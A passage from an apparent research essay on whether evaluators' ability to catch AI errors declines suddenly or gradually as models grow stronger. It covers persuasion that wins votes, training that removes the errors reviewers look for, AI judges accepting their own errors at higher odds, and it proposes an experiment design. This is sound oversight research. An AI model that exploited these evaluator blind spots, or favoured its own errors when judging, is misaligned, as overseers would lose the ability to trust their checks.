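Engels and colleagues also measured general capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, so a model that won votes by being persuasive would count as more capable. Newer models have long since replaced all the ones they tested, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with current models.

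### Why accuracy might drop suddenly

One possible cause of a sudden drop is that judging the outputs starts to require knowledge the evaluator lacks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that some questions need more specialist knowledge than the person has, or knowledge from more fields than any one person can cover. For one evaluator and one error, the change is abrupt, since she either knows that two drugs interact or she doesn't.

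Even if each reviewer's accuracy drops suddenly, the average over many reviewers can fall smoothly. If ten reviewers reach their limits at ten different levels of AI capability, their average accuracy falls in ten small steps, which would look like a slope. If all ten had the same training and so lack the same knowledge, their average falls in one large step. A more varied panel could therefore make the decline gradual, giving the developer time to notice it.

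Accuracy could also drop because models stop making the errors that evaluators look for. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment tended to look for familiar mistakes, which the model made less often after training. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of faulty programs that contain a familiar error and 20% of those that don't. If 80% of a model's faulty programs contain a familiar error, reviewers catch 76% of all its faulty programs. If only 10% of the next version's faulty programs contain one, reviewers catch 27%, even though they check the same way as before.

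The share of errors that evaluators catch could drop suddenly if a developer started training against automatic tests and removed most familiar errors in one release. It would fall gradually if each release removed only a few.

Accuracy can drop most sharply when evaluators defer to the model. The ideal evaluator described earlier, whose own evidence is right 80% of the time, catches 80% of the errors of a model that is right 79% of the time, but none if the model is right 81% of the time. The drop would be less abrupt for real evaluators, who are surer of some answers than others and don't know a model's accuracy so precisely.

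### How a steady decline can look sudden

Some outputs are only useful if an evaluator checks every part of them correctly. If a reader checks each step of a 20-step proof correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, she gets all 20 right 82% of the time. If her accuracy on each step falls to 95%, that drops to 36%, and at 90% it drops to 12%. A nine-point fall in her accuracy on single steps therefore lowers her accuracy on whole proofs by 70 points.

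Longer outputs have the same effect even if the reader's accuracy on each step stays the same. At 99% per step, she checks all of a 100-step proof correctly 37% of the time and all of a 200-step proof 13% of the time.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about whether AI models improve suddenly. Some claimed that large language models show "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and which appear abruptly as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a sum right rises smoothly, but it scores a point only when all five digits are right, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

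On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, showed up under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong characters instead, the jump became a smooth improvement. Apparent jumps also arose because test sets were too small to catch weak models' rare successes and because too few large models were tested to show the gradual improvement.

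The same problems could affect studies of evaluators. If people judge only 20 wrong answers per model, they will usually accept none or one of them whether the false acceptance rate is 1% or 4%, so that rise will be hard to detect. When the rate then reaches 15%, the increase will seem sudden.

But changing the scoring method doesn't always remove a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training on two sets of exam questions. Even when scores were based on the probability a model gave to the right answer, performance began to improve only once training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level.

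*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to scoring arithmetic by the number of wrong characters. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The same objection applies to proofs. A referee who checks 19 steps correctly but misses a fatal error in the twentieth has still accepted an invalid proof, so the fall from 82% to 12% is real for anyone relying on the referee's verdict.

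Single-step accuracy is still useful as an earlier warning. A reader whose accuracy falls from 99% to 95% per step misjudges five times as many steps, and a developer could measure this on short outputs before anyone has to check long ones.

### Human experiments with enough models

Many of the experiments with people compare only two versions of a model, and two points fit a straight line and a step equally well. Wen and colleagues tested two models. Kirchner and colleagues tested three, as did Khan and colleagues. Three models are enough to show that a decline isn't steady, but not to tell a threshold from a gentle bend.

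Two studies used larger sets of models, but neither reports how accurately people judged each model's outputs. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on people but measured persuasion. Zhou and colleagues had people check outputs from a collection of 32 models but didn't report the human errors by model. Their human data are public, so someone could regroup them by model if participants judged enough outputs from each.

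*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, seems to have tested people on more models than any other study that scored them against a known answer. Participants read short news articles, some written by people and some by a GPT-3 model, and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one, not whether it was correct. About 80 people from the general US population took the test for each of eight models of increasing size, using the same 25 headlines. Accuracy excludes "I don't know" answers, and guessing would give 50%.

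| Model size | People's accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small (125 million parameters) | 76% | 72–80% |
| Medium | 61% | 58–65% |
| Large | 68% | 64–72% |
| XL | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

The researchers drew a smooth curve through these results, and the overall trend is clearly downwards. Participants also spent longer on the larger models' articles, so lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. But the table can also be read as showing accuracy falling in steps, with a large drop after the smallest model, little change from Medium to 6.7 billion parameters, and a second drop after that. People did better on the Large model than on the Medium one, which neither a steady decline nor a threshold predicts. Different people judged different models, so some of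 the unevenness may come from differences between the groups.

Accuracy could hardly fall below 52%, so the flattening at the end doesn't show that the decline had stopped. A test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52% for the largest model. Much newer models have since replaced these. Also, people who can't recognise machine-written news might still notice that a claim in it is false.

AI judges are cheaper to test in large numbers, but their results don't show a simple decline either. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), models checked answers to problems sorted into four groups by difficulty. They accepted right answers more often as problems got easier, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. On harder problems, they often rejected a correct answer because it didn't match a wrong one they had worked out themselves. In the hard group, 39.1% of wrongful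 rejections involved this mistake. If people behave similarly, their accuracy could fall as questions get harder even if they don't accept wrong answers more often.

When Don-Yehiya and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Qwen3-8B as the judge of Qwen3-8B's own revisions, accuracy fell to 67.6%, but that comparison includes only two judges.

### An experiment that could decide

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of AI judges, used most of the right design. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. The researchers had collected these answers from the same six models in advance. Every judge saw all of the answers under the same instructions, without being told which model had written each one. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate how lenient each judge was in general from how easy each model's errors were to accept.

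It also found that every judge was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. An AI judge is therefore a poor stand-in for a person when the errors come from that same AI, and the experiment would need human evaluators. It could work like this:

1. Choose six or more models, evenly spaced on a measure of capability that doesn't depend on human votes, such as an index of benchmark results.
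2. Take one set of questions with well-checked answers, and have every model argue for the right answer and for the same wrong answer to each question.
3. Show each evaluator outputs from all the models, with the source hidden, but never two outputs for the same question.
4. Randomly give evaluators different amounts of time, for example 10 or 40 minutes per output.
5. Report the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs separately, and ask evaluators to mark the step where they think an error lies.

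Because the wrong answers are assigned, the researchers would also need a smaller set of errors that the models made on their own.

The time limits help show why accuracy falls. The table below compares two cases in which the evaluator searches for errors at a steady pace, as in the earlier model of checking time. In the first, the first AI model's errors take an average of 5 minutes to find, and each later model's take twice as long as the previous one's. In the second, errors take 5 minutes on average for every AI model, but the evaluator can recognise only 20% of those made by the three strongest.

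| Model | Slower to check, 10 minutes | Slower to check, 40 minutes | Knowledge limit, 10 minutes | Knowledge limit, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 86% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% | 86% | 100% |
| 3 | 39% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 22% | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 12% | 39% | 17% | 20% |
| 6 (strongest) | 6% | 22% | 17% | 20% |

If stronger models' outputs only take longer to check, an evaluator given four times as long can accurately judge a model two places higher in capability. If she has reached the limit of her knowledge, her accuracy still drops between the third and fourth models, however much time she has.

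Such an experiment would be large but possible. Suppose that the false acceptance rate is 30% for the first three of six models and 70% for the last three. The best-fitting straight line would miss the third and fourth rates by about 15 points each. With 200 verdicts on wrong outputs per model, each rate would have a standard error of about 3 points, small enough to detect those misses. With 50 verdicts, the standard error would be about 6.5 points, and the jump would be hard to distinguish from a steady rise.

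Adding an equal number of correct outputs brings the total to 2,400 verdicts for each time limit. With limits of 10 and 40 minutes, these would take at most 2,000 hours, compared with the 469 hours that scientists spent judging peer reviews for Kim and colleagues. The study would actually need more verdicts, and so more hours, because verdicts by the same person or on the same question aren't independent.
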